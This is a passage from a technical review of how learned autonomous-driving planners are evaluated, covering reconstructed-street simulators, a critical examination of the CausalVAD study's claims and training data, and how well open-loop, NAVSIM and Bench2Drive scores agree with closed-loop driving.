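Newer simulators reconstruct real streets from recordings to make their images less artificial. *HUGSIM* (2024) builds its scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, as NAVSIM v2 does, but renders a new view after every action, from wherever the car is. It also updates the positions of other road users. The benchmark has more than 400 scenarios, based on over 70 sequences from nuScenes, Waymo and two other datasets.

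AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, also lets planners drive in reconstructions of real recordings. Papers increasingly use such environments alongside other benchmarks. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports results on both versions of NAVSIM and on HUGSIM, and *RAD-2* (2026) includes closed-loop tests in a Gaussian-splatting environment.

These simulators let researchers compare open-loop and closed-loop performance without switching from real streets to computer graphics. NeuroNCAP, which creates dangerous encounters in reconstructed nuScenes scenes, found that planners with strong open-loop results still collide. So artificial-looking streets cannot be the whole reason for poor closed-loop results. Open-loop and closed-loop results can also disagree in simpler simulations based on real recordings. In a 2023 competition on the nuPlan benchmark, the best open-loop planner drove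 poorly in closed loop. *DriveFoundry* (2026) reports both kinds of test on PhysicalAI, a dataset of real drives. Its larger model had the most accurate single paths in the open-loop test, and in closed loop it made slightly less progress but had a lower safety risk.

Reconstructed scenes are incomplete because a recording shows a street only from where the original car drove, and it may show a parked car from only one side. If the ego vehicle changes lanes or turns around, the simulator has to render surfaces that no camera recorded, which typically produces blurred surfaces, holes and floating fragments. HUGSIM lists views far from the recorded path and complete views of vehicles among the main difficulties.

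These faults matter most for planners that drift. As the car leaves the recorded path, the rendered images get worse, which may make the next plan worse and take the car further off the path. The result looks like the accumulating error that Ross and Bagnell described, but it is partly caused by the renderer. Cao and colleagues found that a planner scored almost the same on real and rendered images, but they compared only views that a camera had recorded.

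*ConFixGS* (2026) repairs reconstructed driving scenes with a diffusion model, a generative model that can fill in missing detail. The filled-in surfaces are guesses about what was there, even if they look convincing. If the model removed a distant cyclist or added something resembling a kerb, the planner might respond correctly to the image and still receive a bad score.

A simulator built from real images can still test planners on scenes they have seen before. HUGSIM takes some of its streets from nuScenes and Waymo, which researchers also use for training, so a planner may already have seen a test street in the original recording. The HUGSIM paper also suggests using the simulator to fine-tune planners. A planner fine-tuned on the same scenes used to test it could memorise them, just as it could memorise a town in CARLA.

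## One planner on three benchmarks: the CausalVAD study

Tang and colleagues designed the planner CausalVAD to resist causal confusion and tested it on all three benchmarks. It is VAD with two extra modules meant to remove misleading context from the network's description of the scene. They conclude from its scores, and from further tests with false speed readings, that it relies on "universal causal mechanisms" instead of the statistics of one dataset.

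### How CausalVAD removes context

VAD describes a scene with queries, lists of numbers that the network fills in from camera images. Object queries represent vehicles and pedestrians, and map queries represent lane lines, crossings and road edges. Agent queries represent how other road users are likely to move. The network then combines information from the agent and map queries in an ego query, which it turns into a plan.

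Tang and colleagues argue that context can mislead VAD at each of these stages. VAD may recognise a pedestrian partly because there is a pushchair nearby. It may predict that a bus in a straight lane will carry on straight, and miss the start of a lane change. When planning, it may use the junction shortcut described earlier.

The researchers first run an ordinary trained VAD once over the whole training set and store its queries. They then cluster similar queries and take the centre of each cluster as a prototype, which they treat as a typical driving context. They use 10 prototypes for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for agents. Finally, they train CausalVAD from scratch, with the two modules in place and the prototypes fixed.

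The first module corrects the scores used to classify the object a query represents. It measures how closely the query matches each prototype and uses this to estimate how much the context raises or lowers each score. It then multiplies each estimate by a learned factor and subtracts the result from the score.

The second module corrects the queries themselves before the network uses them for prediction or planning:

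S<sub>clean</sub> = S<sub>in</sub> − G × C

Here S<sub>in</sub> is the original query, and C is the part of the query that the module attributes to context. The module builds C from the prototypes. The gate G is a set of learned weights between 0 and 1 that determine how much of C to remove. Before planning, the module uses the map prototypes to correct agent queries and the agent prototypes to correct map queries.

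Suppose a bus is starting to move into the ego vehicle's lane. One number in its query represents carrying on straight and has the value 0.9, and another represents sideways movement and has the value 0.2. The query resembles a prototype for straight lanes, which accounts for 0.8 of the first number and none of the second. With a gate of 0.75, the first number falls to 0.9 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.3, while the second stays at 0.2. The sideways movement is now much more prominent. (Real queries rarely contain numbers with such tidy meanings.)

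The procedure does not identify which contexts are misleading. Clustering finds common patterns, whether or not they are good reasons to act. The training loss is the same as VAD's, so training still favours any cue that helps the planner match the recordings. If slowing at every junction lowers the loss, the gate can learn to leave that cue in place. Tang and colleagues fixed the prototypes because the network could otherwise cancel the subtraction by changing them, but it could still cancel it by closing the gate.

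The prototypes may not represent contexts. Tang and colleagues chose the number of each kind to match the 10 object categories in nuScenes, its 3 types of map element, and the 6 possible paths that the network predicts for each road user. The three map prototypes could be a typical lane line, a typical crossing and a typical road edge, with none for a junction.

### Two assumptions behind the subtraction

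Tang and colleagues derive their method from the backdoor adjustment formula, which averages over all contexts. A network cannot list every context, so they call the method a tractable approximation and do not claim to prove that it recovers the causal effect. The approximation depends on two assumptions.

The first is that a feature is the sum of a causal part and a context part:

φ(S, z) ≈ φ<sub>causal</sub>(S) + λ φ<sub>spur</sub>(z)

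In every context, a braking car would then add the same amount to the score for slowing down. The second assumption is that averaging the scores over contexts and then converting them into probabilities gives about the same answer as averaging the probabilities.

The earlier junction example shows how inaccurate both assumptions can be. For a choice between two options, the score corresponds to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A braking lead car raises the log-odds of slowing by 2.5 at junctions and by 4.7 elsewhere, so the first assumption fails. Averaging the log-odds over contexts gives a probability of slowing of 0.89 with a braking lead car and 0.13 without one, a difference of about 0.77. The correct causal difference is 0.67 and the uncorrected one is 0.83, so relying on the second assumption removes only about two-fifths of the bias. CausalVAD never makes this calculation, so its errors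 could be smaller or larger.

One step in the derivation is also imprecise. The formula keeps the average influence of context in the adjusted prediction, but the modules subtract all influence of context. The two can be reconciled if the modules remove the influence of the current scene's context, because the missing average is then a constant that the network can learn to add back. This requires the prototypes to capture only misleading context.

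The second assumption concerns class probabilities, so it fits the first module. A planned path is a series of positions, so the derivation applies less directly to the planning stage, where the junction shortcut would arise. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the subtraction removes shortcuts there.

### Results against VAD-tiny

Tang and colleagues compare CausalVAD mainly with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD, on which they built it.

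| Measure | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, L2 error (m) | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| nuScenes, collision rate (%) | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| nuScenes, L2 error on straight stretches (m) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| nuScenes, L2 error in turns (m) | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| NAVSIM, PDM Score | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive, Driving Score | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Bench2Drive, Success Rate (%) | 14.18 | 19.42 |

CausalVAD is better on every measure. The turns are the most relevant to shortcuts, because driving straight by default fails there. CausalVAD's L2 error is 36% lower than VAD-tiny's in turns and 27% lower on straight stretches, which fits the claim that it relies less on that default. However, a weaker habit of driving straight cannot explain a gain of 27% on straight stretches, where the habit works well. The collision rate in turns fell by only a third, from 0.29% to 0.19%, so most of the overall fall of three-quarters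 came from straight driving. (For both planners, the overall L2 error is lower than the errors for straight stretches and turns, so Tang and colleagues presumably calculated the separate figures somewhat differently.)

Better perception could account for much of the improvement. CausalVAD's object detection score rose from 27.4 to 30.5, and its average error in predicting other road users' paths fell from 0.87 to 0.72 metres. A planner that locates other vehicles more accurately would probably score higher on all three benchmarks even if it still relied on the same shortcuts.

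Tang and colleagues also tested the modules separately. The first lowered the L2 error to 0.63 metres and the second to 0.57. Together they add only 4.7 million parameters to a network of 119.3 million, so the larger size probably explains little of the improvement. The modules also lowered the L2 error of SparseDrive, a planner with a different structure, from 0.58 to 0.53 metres.

These experiments show that the modules are useful, but not that they work by removing misleading context. A good control would keep the modules and replace the prototypes with random vectors. If that version did equally well, the content of the prototypes could not be the reason for the gain. Tang and colleagues instead varied the number of prototypes and the clustering algorithm, and the L2 error stayed between 0.53 and 0.58 metres.

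The Bench2Drive result is less certain than the others. A gain of 5.2 percentage points in Success Rate is about 11 or 12 of the 220 routes. If each planner drove every route once and the outcomes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points, so chance could account for much of the gain. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because both planners drove the same routes and the scores may be averages over several runs. (A rate of 14.18% would be 31.2 successful routes, which a single full run cannot produce.)

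### Altered speed on three benchmarks

Tang and colleagues also gave both trained planners false speed readings. They describe VAD-tiny as having no ego-status inputs, so the reading presumably enters through the image encoder. Each table cell lists VAD-tiny's result first and CausalVAD's second.

| Reported speed | nuScenes, L2 error (m) | NAVSIM, PDM Score | Bench2Drive, Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
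| Correct | 0.74 / 0.54 | 80.5 / 87.2 | 42.73 / 49.83 |
| Zero | 6.94 / 4.80 | 47.1 / 58.1 | 12.09 / 18.05 |
| Half | 3.80 / 2.84 | 76.8 / 83.4 | 39.21 / 45.14 |
| One and a half times | 4.08 / 3.26 | 65.3 / 74.3 | 20.95 / 28.10 |
| 100 metres per second | 18.31 / 6.01 | 15.9 / 25.7 | 2.91 / 6.49 |

CausalVAD does better in every row, but it also did better before the speed was changed, so dependence on speed has to be judged by how much the results change. That comparison is mixed. On nuScenes, a speed reading of zero increases VAD-tiny's error by 6.20 metres and CausalVAD's by 4.26 metres, but both increases are roughly ninefold. CausalVAD therefore looks less dependent on speed only if the increases are compared in metres rather than as ratios.

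On Bench2Drive, the choice of measure has the opposite effect. With a reading of zero, CausalVAD loses slightly more points than VAD-tiny (31.8 against 30.6) but keeps a larger share of its original score (36% against 28%). With a reading of half speed, the two planners lose almost the same number of points on NAVSIM, and CausalVAD loses slightly more on Bench2Drive.

The clearest difference is at 100 metres per second, where CausalVAD's L2 error is a third of VAD-tiny's. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that CausalVAD has learned to check the speed reading against the images, but its response to speed may instead level off at extreme values. The half-speed test helps to separate these explanations because half the true speed is a believable reading, so a planner could detect the error only by comparing it with the images. In that test, both planners' errors rise about fivefold, which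 suggests that neither checks the reading effectively.

As with the earlier speed test on VAD-Base, sensitivity to speed does not prove that the planner uses a shortcut, because speed does affect where the car will be. The shortcut would be to treat falling speed as the reason to brake. Changing the speed reading in every scene does not distinguish this from legitimate use of speed.

Tang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when explaining the extreme readings. They write that a valid causal model should become less certain or make larger errors when the reported speed contradicts the car's changing position. But they also count CausalVAD's smaller errors as evidence in its favour. On that reasoning, either a large or a small increase in error could support the causal interpretation, so the test cannot provide evidence against it.

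The scoring rules affect these results too. On nuScenes, halving the speed and multiplying it by 1.5 worsen the results by similar amounts. On NAVSIM, halving it lowers the score by about 4 points, while multiplying it by 1.5 lowers it by 13 to 15. A planner that underestimates its speed probably plans too short a path and mainly loses points for progress, while one that overestimates it may run into something and score zero for the scene.

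### Noise in the agent and map queries

Tang and colleagues also added random noise to the agent or map queries. They describe the noise as amplifying misleading connections, and interpret CausalVAD's stability as proof that training had cut those connections. At the highest noise level in the map queries, VAD-tiny's L2 error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 metres and CausalVAD's from 0.54 to 0.86. With the same noise in the agent queries, VAD-tiny's collision rate rose from 0.44% to 1.87% and CausalVAD's from 0.11% to 0.38%.

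CausalVAD is clearly more stable here, and on the map test it has the advantage whether the results are compared as ratios or differences. But the agent and map queries also carry the real reasons for driving decisions, such as a braking car or a bend in the road, so noise in them should harm a planner that uses those reasons properly. A planner that ignored other vehicles completely would be perfectly stable when its agent queries were noisy, but it would drive into the stopped lorry. CausalVAD's low collision rate makes it unlikely that it ignores other vehicles completely, but the test cannot show whether it lost misleading connections, useful ones or both.

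Tang and colleagues also present a scene in which a vehicle cuts in. VAD-tiny concentrates on the ego vehicle's past path and fails to slow in time, while CausalVAD concentrates on the other vehicle and slows safely, as a causally robust planner should. But the researchers selected this single scene and did not compare it with the same scene without the intruding vehicle.

### Did the planners train only on nuScenes?

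The NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores would be much stronger evidence of generalisation if CausalVAD had never trained on those benchmarks. In their supplement, Tang and colleagues write that they trained it only on nuScenes and ran it on the other two benchmarks without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. This statement appears to cover the main results, because the supplement repeats the scores of 87.2 and 49.83. The paper also describes only one training procedure, with 60 passes through the data, and none for NAVSIM or Bench2Drive.

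It is less clear how the researchers trained the baselines. In *MomADv2*, Song and colleagues list VAD with a Driving Score of 42.35 and a Success Rate of 15.00%, in a table of planners trained on Bench2Drive's base training set. VAD-tiny's scores in the CausalVAD study are 42.73 and 14.18%. If VAD-tiny had been trained only on nuScenes, a smaller model with no training on CARLA images would have driven in CARLA about as well as a larger one trained on them.

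Driving Scores in the forties do not require much skill. The blind planner that held a speed of 5 metres per second scored 48.57 on its ten-route subset. VAD-tiny's NAVSIM score of 80.5 is harder to explain this way, because the blind Ego Status MLP scored only 65.6 despite training on NAVSIM's own data.

Running a nuScenes planner on NAVSIM also poses practical obstacles. CausalVAD predicts three seconds of driving, but NAVSIM requires a four-second plan. nuScenes has six cameras and NAVSIM has eight, and the two datasets derive their navigation commands differently. Adapting a planner to these differences is possible without retraining, for example by extrapolating the fourth second, but Tang and colleagues do not explain how they did it.

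The study's UniAD figures exactly match published ones: 83.4 on NAVSIM, and 45.81 and 16.36% on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues collected the same three figures from other papers for *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. The Bench2Drive figures also appear in the *MomADv2* table of planners trained for that benchmark. UniAD's result is therefore not zero-shot, at least on Bench2Drive, although it appears in the same table as CausalVAD's. Copying published scores is normal, but readers need to know which planners were trained on the benchmark.

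Tang and colleagues mark the two VAD baselines as their own re-implementations, without giving their training data for NAVSIM or Bench2Drive. This leaves three main possibilities:

- Both CausalVAD and VAD-tiny trained only on nuScenes. The comparison between them would be fair, but VAD-tiny would have transferred remarkably well too. Since Tang and colleagues regard VAD-tiny as causally confused, good transfer alone could not be a sign of causal understanding. Only CausalVAD's lead over it could be.
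- CausalVAD trained only on nuScenes, while VAD-tiny trained on each benchmark's own data. CausalVAD would then have beaten a planner with a considerable advantage, which would be the strongest evidence of transfer.
- Both planners trained on each benchmark's own data. The scores would then compare two designs under familiar conditions. "Zero-shot" could refer only to the false speed readings, which neither planner had encountered in training.

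Read literally, the supplement's wording rules out the third possibility. The baseline scores would be least surprising under the second or third. This does not show that the reported scores are wrong.

Readers could answer the question from the code, which Tang and colleagues promised to release once the paper was accepted. The paper appeared at CVPR 2026, a major computer vision conference, but there seems to be no public repository as of December 2026.

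### Planners retrained for each benchmark

Two other studies from 2026 report results on the same three benchmarks and state their training procedures more clearly. MomADv2 stores information from its earlier plans and reuses it only when it fits the current navigation command. Song and colleagues' GraphWorld represents the ego vehicle and nearby road users as a graph and uses their interactions to improve long plans.

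Both studies retrain for every benchmark, with 20 passes through the data for nuScenes, 2 for Bench2Drive and 100 for NAVSIM. They also change the underlying planner. MomADv2 builds on an earlier planner, MomAD, for nuScenes and Bench2Drive, and GraphWorld builds mainly on SparseDrive, but both use TransFuser for NAVSIM. The name "MomADv2" therefore refers to a set of modules in different networks, each with its own learned weights.

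The table shows each method's score after that of the planner it builds on.

| Method | Training data | NAVSIM, PDM Score | Bench2Drive, Driving Score | Bench2Drive, Success Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVAD | nuScenes only, according to the supplement | 80.5 → 87.2 | 42.73 → 49.83 | 14.18 → 19.42 |
| MomADv2 | Each benchmark's own | 84.0 → 89.9 | 47.91 → 52.32 | 18.11 → 24.24 |
| GraphWorld | Each benchmark's own | 85.1 → 90.1 | 44.54 → 51.55 | 16.71 → 25.47 |

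CausalVAD, MomADv2 and GraphWorld produce gains of similar size, although only CausalVAD tries to remove confounding. The closest match to CausalVAD is a version of GraphWorld built on VAD instead of SparseDrive. Its Driving Score on Bench2Drive rose from 42.87 to 50.78, and CausalVAD's score started and ended at almost the same values. A consistent improvement across three benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that removing confounding caused it, because better memory or better modelling of other road users can have the same effect.

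### Why retraining and transfer answer different questions

Let s(A, B) be the score of a planner trained on dataset A and tested on benchmark B. MomADv2 and GraphWorld measure s(nuScenes, nuScenes), s(NAVSIM, NAVSIM) and s(Bench2Drive, Bench2Drive). These scores show whether a design can learn to drive well from several kinds of data, which is useful to a developer who plans to collect new training data for every city or type of car.

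These results are weak evidence of whether one trained planner would cope in a new place, because a design that is retrained on each dataset can learn a different shortcut from each, such as extrapolating the car's motion on nuScenes and memorising streets in CARLA. Its scores would then be stable across benchmarks without exposing the shortcuts.

Zero-shot transfer measures scores such as s(nuScenes, Bench2Drive) without changing the learned weights. A shortcut that works only on nuScenes should lower the score, so this is a more demanding test of what the planner has learned. Failures are also harder to interpret, because unfamiliar images, a different camera layout or a new controller could be responsible.

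A zero-shot score needs a reference point. The cost of transferring a design from nuScenes to Bench2Drive is:

s(Bench2Drive, Bench2Drive) − s(nuScenes, Bench2Drive)

If VAD-tiny trained only on nuScenes, and the published VAD result can fairly replace the missing first term, VAD-tiny's drop in score from moving to a new environment is 42.35 − 42.73, or about zero. CausalVAD's drop is unknown because Tang and colleagues report only one score for it on Bench2Drive. CausalVAD could drive better than VAD-tiny everywhere and still lose more when it moves to a new environment.

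Stating the training data behind each score would resolve most of the uncertainty. If the weights were also released, other researchers could confirm that statement by running the nuScenes versions of VAD-tiny and CausalVAD on the other benchmarks. To measure transfer, they would also have to train both designs on Bench2Drive and run all four planners several times on each of its 220 routes.

Suppose VAD-tiny and CausalVAD scored 45 and 52 when trained on Bench2Drive, but 25 and 45 when trained on nuScenes. VAD-tiny would have lost 20 points and CausalVAD only 7, which would be good evidence that CausalVAD's training helps it to transfer. If the nuScenes-trained versions scored 25 and 32 instead, both would have lost 20 points. CausalVAD would still be the better planner, but its advantage would have nothing to do with transfer. Even the first result would not rule out that CausalVAD relies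 on cues that nuScenes and CARLA share, such as junctions where cars often brake.

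## How far scores on different benchmarks agree

If two benchmarks measure the same ability, planners that do well on one should do well on the other. Researchers check this by running many planners on both and calculating a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ uses only the rankings. It is 1 if both benchmarks rank the planners identically, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

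### Early results in CARLA and nuPlan

Codevilla and others (2018) reported that, in the CARLA simulator, a planner's error on recorded driving can be a poor predictor of how well it drives. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found a negative relation between open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving.

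Planners on nuPlan receive a detailed map and the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. The open-loop score compares an eight-second plan with the human driver's path. The closed-loop scores are based on 15 seconds of driving by the planner and measure collisions, progress, comfort and whether it stays on the road. Other vehicles repeat their recorded motion in the non-reactive version and follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in the reactive version. This rule also moves the traffic in NAVSIM v2, and it can drive the ego vehicle along the centre of a lane.

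| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rule-based, with learned changes | 84 | 93 | 92 |

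IDM, which dates from 2000, had the worst open-loop score but drove better than all four learned planners. In one scene, it lost open-loop points for taking a different lane from the human, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

Spearman's ρ between the open-loop and non-reactive closed-loop scores is −0.89 for the first six planners in the table. Adding PDM-Hybrid changes it to −0.47, so the coefficient depends heavily on the choice of planners.

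PDM-Hybrid also shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise without its driving improving. It uses a small network to change the positions in PDM-Closed's plan that are more than two seconds ahead. Since nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, the car drives exactly as before, yet the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the network change the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

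Another of their comparisons resembles the GTA V experiment described earlier. Giving a simple version of PDM-Open two seconds of the car's past motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its reactive closed-loop score from 51 to 38. Causal confusion would produce this pattern. When the network also received the centre line of its route, the past motion made almost no difference to either score.

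The rule-based planners succeeded with perfect information about their surroundings, which a camera-based planner lacks. PDM-Closed also chooses its plans with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score, so part of its lead may come from this similarity.

### How closely NAVSIM's scores track closed-loop driving

The PDM Score is designed to agree with closed-loop results better than distance from the human's path does, without requiring closed-loop simulation. *NAVSIM* compares it with closed-loop results on nuPlan for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in 396 scenes. For all five types of planner, the PDM Score was positively related to closed-loop results and agreed with them better than nuPlan's open-loop score did.

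The agreement grew stronger when the closed-loop drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, when the planners replanned twice a second instead of ten times, or when the PDM Score covered longer plans, up to eight seconds. Replacing the replayed traffic with reactive vehicles made little difference. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from errors that build up over time than from other vehicles' reactions, although the reactive vehicles all followed the simple IDM rule.

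Cao and colleagues ran a similar study for the two-stage test in NAVSIM v2, with 37 rule-based and 46 learned planners. The Pearson correlation with scores from eight-second closed-loop drives was 0.83 for single-stage scores and 0.89 for two-stage scores. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit accounts for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop scores when it uses single-stage scores and about 80% when it uses two-stage scores.

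The improvement is plausible but less certain than it would be with 83 independent planners. Treating the planners as independent gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlation of about 0.75 to 0.89 with one stage and 0.83 to 0.93 with two, but these are too narrow because the 46 learned planners are variants of just two designs. Cao and colleagues also chose the weighting of the second stage and the rule for combining the stages partly because these choices gave the highest correlation on the same planners, so the correlation is probably somewhat lower for new designs.

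The study also provides little evidence about NAVSIM v2's synthesised images, because the planners received maps and true positions, as nuPlan requires. The result supports the use of the new starting positions and the scoring. A camera-based planner could rank differently if it handles rendered views poorly.

### Eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues compared camera-based planners on two benchmarks, using published results for 15 methods. Eight of the methods had both a PDM Score on NAVSIM and a Driving Score on Bench2Drive.

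| Planner | PDM Score | Rank | Driving Score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

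With n planners and rank differences d, Spearman's coefficient is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.905, which confirms the published value of 0.90. In 25 of the 28 pairs of planners, the one with the higher PDM Score also has the higher Driving Score.

With only eight planners, the usual approximation gives a wide 95% interval for the correlation, from about 0.55 to 0.98, so the true relation could be moderate or nearly perfect. Driving Scores also vary by about five points between runs of the same model, more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt.

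Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest planners, which rank the same on both benchmarks. Among the top five, ρ falls from 0.90 to 0.60, so the PDM Score is less helpful for choosing between two strong planners than the overall correlation suggests.

Adding a ninth planner, iPad, to the table lowers ρ further, to 0.83. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a PDM Score of 91.7 and a Driving Score of 65.02 for a single design. MomADv2, from the previous section, would lower ρ again, because its PDM Score of 89.9 is slightly above VADv2's but its Driving Score of 52.32 is 24 points lower. However, MomADv2 uses a different underlying network on each benchmark, so it would not meet Wang and colleagues' requirement that the two configurations match.

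#### Progress and collision avoidance

Wang and colleagues also correlated the parts of the PDM Score with the Driving Score. The intervals and the last column of this table are derived from their published figures.

| NAVSIM measure | ρ with Driving Score | Approximate 95% interval | ρ without SafeDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM Score | 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Ego progress | 0.83 | 0.31 to 0.97 | 0.89 |
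| Drivable area compliance | 0.71 | 0.02 to 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | −0.20 to 0.91 | 0.79 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 | −0.38 to 0.88 | 0.67 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that progress is the best single predictor and collision avoidance a much weaker one, but the intervals overlap too widely to establish this order. Leaving out SafeDrive puts drivable area compliance ahead of progress. These planners' collision subscores also span a narrow range, so small differences decide the ranking. The low figure for collision avoidance reflects this and does not mean that avoiding collisions matters little.

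SafeDrive has the best scores for collisions, road keeping and time to collision, but ranks only fifth in Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say leads to slow-driving penalties and timeouts. But the Driving Scores in their comparison follow the Bench2Drive protocol, which excludes slow-driving penalties. SafeDrive also has a higher progress score (84.3) than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both have better Driving Scores. Timeouts could still play a part, but checking this would require counting them. Excessive caution is an even less likely explanation for iPad, which has a progress score of 88.0 and drives faster than the surrounding traffic on Bench2Drive.

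They also propose a simpler score, the product of collision avoidance, road keeping and progress. It ranks the eight planners in the same order as the PDM Score, so its correlation with the Driving Score is also 0.90. This suggests that comfort and time to collision add little when comparing these planners, but it does not independently confirm the correlation with the Driving Score.

The study was meant to test the newer measures in NAVSIM v2, but only five of the collected planners have both an extended PDM Score and a Driving Score. The ρ between the two scores is 0.40 for those five, but the sample is far too small to show whether the extended score predicts closed-loop driving better or worse than the original PDM Score.

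#### A correction to the figure for L2 error

For seven planners, Wang and colleagues compare L2 error with the Driving Score and print a Spearman correlation of −0.36. The values in their own table give a different result:

| Planner | L2 error (m) | Rank, lowest error first | Driving Score | Rank, lowest score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 1 | 37.72 | 2 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 2 | 52.80 | 6 |
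| VAD | 0.91 | 3 | 39.42 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 4 | 65.89 | 7 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 5 | 39.88 | 4 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 6 | 42.91 | 5 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 7 | 23.63 | 1 |

The squared rank differences sum to 64, so ρ = 1 − 384/336 = −0.14. A useful error measure would have a strongly negative correlation, because planners with lower errors should drive better. The corrected figure therefore gives slightly stronger support than the printed one to the paper's conclusion that L2 error is a poor guide.

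This coefficient is no more precise than the others. Its interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.68, and leaving out TCP changes the estimate to +0.37. A larger table in *iPad* lists L2 errors and Driving Scores for 11 planners and planner variants. The correlation between the two measures is −0.26, which is also too weak to distinguish from no relation.

The results of −0.14 for L2 error and 0.90 for the PDM Score are not directly comparable, because they come from different sets of planners and different scoring protocols. UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both sets. The PDM Score ranks these three in the same order as the Driving Score, while L2 error ranks them in the reverse order.

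### Different stages of one planner

Planners from different research groups differ in size, sensors and training methods, any of which could affect both open-loop and closed-loop scores. Guo and colleagues avoided most of these differences by comparing checkpoints, copies of a network saved at different points in its training. They randomly chose 20 checkpoints from two versions of the planner iPad, all saved after the tenth pass through the training data, and correlated their open-loop results with their closed-loop results on Bench2Drive.

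Checkpoints with higher overall open-loop scores and progress scores tended to perform better in closed-loop tests, but those that scored higher on collision avoidance and time to collision against recorded traffic tended to perform worse.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the replayed traffic could be the cause. Suppose the ego vehicle has to merge into a busy lane. In the recording, the next car in that lane keeps its speed, so a plan that merges in front of it counts as a collision. In CARLA, the car may slow down and let the ego vehicle in. A checkpoint that always waits would have a better open-loop collision score but might never complete the route.

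Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing reactive and replayed traffic. The checkpoints may also have differed so little in collision avoidance that chance or the stage of training produced the negative correlation. Comfort was negatively correlated too, which they attribute to Bench2Drive's many emergencies, where hard braking is the right response.

Collision avoidance correlates positively with driving performance across eight planners (0.45) but negatively across checkpoints of iPad. Both results can hold because a better design may improve collision avoidance and driving together, while further training of a single design improves caution or progress at the expense of the other. A developer who chooses a checkpoint based on the correlation across planners could therefore choose the wrong one.

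### Unfamiliar images and longer drives

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, tried to separate two reasons planners do worse in closed loop. The planner may fail to recognise simulated scenes, or its training may have rewarded the wrong thing, which they call objective mismatch. A planner typically learns to produce a good four-second plan from a recorded position, but in closed loop it carries out only the beginning of each plan before making another.

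BridgeSim converts scenes from nuPlan, nuScenes, Waymo and CARLA into one format and runs them in MetaDrive, a simulator with computer-generated images. All planners use the same type of controller. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average of the extended PDM Score without its progress part.

Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of the images by keeping the car on its recorded path and changing only the images the planner received. The planner predicted much worse paths from computer-generated images. The researchers then trained a separate network on pairs of real and computer-generated images to translate between the features the planner extracts from each. This recovered much of the lost accuracy without retraining the planner, so they describe the image problem as largely recoverable.

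That experiment measures the distance between the human's path and the closest of the planner's candidate paths. It shows that the candidates again included a good path, but not that the planner would have chosen it. The researchers also report better closed-loop scores with the translated features.

To test for objective mismatch, Zhao and colleagues had the same planners drive by choosing between candidate plans, first with their own learned scoring and then with the true extended PDM Score. The gap between the two sets of results widened once the drives lasted longer than the four-second plans. They conclude that objective mismatch is the main reason for poor closed-loop driving.

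However, the gap includes recognition mistakes as well as the effects of training on the wrong objective. The true score uses the real map and the real positions of other vehicles, so it can reject a path into a lorry that the planner failed to detect. The same applies to the full method that Zhao and colleagues propose, which raised the driving score of a planner called RAP from 52.1 to 80.9. The method assumes access to an accurate map and the speeds of nearby vehicles, and it chooses plans using nearly the same score that the benchmark uses to evaluate them.

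#### Agreement falls as drives get longer

Zhao and colleagues also correlated four-second open-loop scores with closed-loop scores over 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The correlation fell sharply once the drive was longer than the plan. They used about five planners, so the exact coefficients mean little, but the weaker correlation on longer drives matches the finding in *NAVSIM* that scores from shorter closed-loop drives agree better with the PDM Score.

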